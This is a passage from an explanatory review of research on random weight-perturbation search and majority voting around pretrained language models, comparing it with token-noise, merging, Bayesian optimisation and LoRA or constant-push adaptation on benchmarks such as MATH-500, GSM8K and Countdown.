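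Voting explains another part of the gains. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and showed that most of them don't require changing the weights. Instead, they added a random number to each vocabulary token's score before the model chose the next token. Each "copy" of the model had its own fixed set of random numbers, which made it slightly more likely to choose certain tokens on every question. Selection and voting worked as before.

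On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in all the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of copies. In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, with 5,000 copies each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable, and each was better in three of the other six.

Even selection was often unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues drew 50 ordinary random answers per problem from the unaltered OLMo model, and a vote among them scored 77.7% on MATH-500 and 92.1% on Countdown. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for such a vote on Countdown, and had found a correct answer among 50 attempts for 67.5% of the problems. A vote can hardly succeed on problems where every attempt fails, so the two groups must have sampled or scored the answers very differently, which makes Gan and Isola's comparison with plain voting unreliable.

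*Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026), which adjusts the scale of the noise for different parts of the network, also attributes most of its gain on GSM8K to how the copies' correct answers are spread across questions. Suppose each of 50 copies answers 60% of questions correctly. The vote scores 60% if they all succeed on the same questions, but 100% if 30 of the 50 are right on every question, even though no single copy has improved.

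But voting can't be the whole explanation, because evolution strategies raised Llama's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 60.3% with a single model and one answer per question. Solution density also measures each copy separately. The random token preferences show that a gain need not come from a specialised network near the pretrained weights. Dufour and colleagues accept, however, that useful structure may still exist in the weights, particularly in models larger than the 7 billion parameters they tested.

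### Searching with fewer guesses

RandOpt uses the scores from its 5,000 tests only to pick the top 50, which discards most of the information in them. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, looked for patterns in the successful noise. They repeatedly split the best 50 of 500 copies into two halves and compared them. The halves varied along some of the same few directions in all 25 combinations of model and task, but shared a reliable average direction in only 10. Averaging the successful noise would therefore often cancel out the useful part.

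Their method merges the noise into one model, giving more weight to noise that scores well and agrees with the rest of the group. It keeps the result only if it helps on examples held back from the merging. With a tenth of RandOpt's copies, it recovered more than half of the gain from 50 votes while giving one answer per question. Llama's Countdown score rose to 42.3%.

Cendra and colleagues searched a random 64-dimensional slice of the weight space using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new guess from a statistical model of the scores so far. On Countdown, the best single model from 200 guesses scored slightly higher on average than the best from 1,000 RandOpt guesses, at 9.3% against 6.8% for the smallest Qwen model and 19.7% against 18.9% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Random guesses within the slice did no better than random guesses across all the weights, so the advantage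 came from how Bayesian optimisation chose its guesses.

More effective search also made overfitting worse. When a search tries thousands of models on a few hundred questions, some will score well by luck. On MATH-500, Bayesian optimisation found the models with the highest scores on the 200 selection examples, but those models did worse than the original model on new problems. On GSM8K, using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 raised the weakest run from about 68% to about 71%.

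Some good solutions are also hard to find again. One of ten runs with the 3-billion-parameter model found a model that scored 34.5% on Countdown, while the next best reached 21.3%. Later runs never found the 34.5% model again, even within the same slice.

### Selecting old abilities or finding new ones

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that adapting a model mostly pushes it towards something it can already do. They studied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained update to each weight matrix. For each matrix, they split the update's contribution to the model's internal state into an average over all inputs and a part that varies with the input. Keeping only the average preserved 85% of the improvement across 17 tasks and 18 models.

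They then trained only a constant push, one vector per layer that is the same for every input. Average accuracy reached 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the push had about 40,000 trained parameters, while LoRA had 9.2 million. Because the push is the same for every question, the model's unchanged weights must compute the answer to each one.

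The average preserved less of the improvement when the model had to learn something arbitrary. It kept 88% of the gain for traits such as answering in French and 92% for simple operations such as returning the last word, but 74% for a letter cipher and a made-up lookup table. However, a constant push trained directly on the cipher and the table did as well as LoRA, so a constant can store some new information. The success of a constant push therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the skill.

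Gröger and colleagues tested this more directly by examining the model before fine-tuning. They used six artificial rules, such as giving a label that depends on the number of words in a list, and tried to predict the answer from the model's internal states with a linear formula. In four models, the constant push learned only rules whose answers the formula could already recover. Both the formula and the constant push failed on the number of vowels modulo 3, where guessing gets one answer in three right. A large LoRA reached 55% and 52% on that rule in the two models where they tried it. Fine-tuning can therefore add something that pretraining left out, though here it did so only partially.

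They also repeated the random search, with 300 noisy copies at each noise level. They tested the copies on 32 questions and retested the best 20 on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points on the new questions and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, they found experts among the copies of 12 of the 18 models. In the most favourable models, 87% of the 20 retested copies passed. In four of the twelve, 3% or less passed, which could be luck on a test of 64 questions.

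The share of experts did not depend on size alone. It was 12% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and 87% for one with 3 billion. Strong models may have less room to gain 10 points on an easy test.

The search did much worse on nine specific behaviours, finding experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. All 12 involved copying, a conditional form of copying, or writing in bullet points. It found none for the cipher, the lookup table, answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic.

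Instruction-tuned models can answer in French when told to, so those last three failures can't be due to missing ability. Gröger and colleagues attribute them to how precise the push has to be. They varied the strength and direction of a trained push and measured how much it could change before losing half its effect. French, the pirate and the critic had the narrowest working regions. Across all nine behaviours, random search found experts in none of the combinations in the narrowest quarter and 17% of those in the widest quarter.

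Random search can therefore miss an ability that the model has, and its failure on the cipher and the table doesn't prove that no nearby weights would work. Even if 300 tries find nothing, up to about 1% of nearby weights could still work. But the search succeeded only on tasks that pretraining had prepared the model for, and the same search from untrained weights stayed near zero at every size.

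Random search around pretrained weights is therefore much better described as quickly selecting existing abilities than as quickly discovering new ones. The jump on Countdown still counts as a new capability if the standard is reliable performance, but it is not evidence that a few thousand guesses could have built the arithmetic and language abilities that the solutions rely on.

That slower work had already happened during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues observed part of it by adapting saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could teach the model at least 40 of the scripts, but a constant push worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, a constant push worked for 38 to 41.
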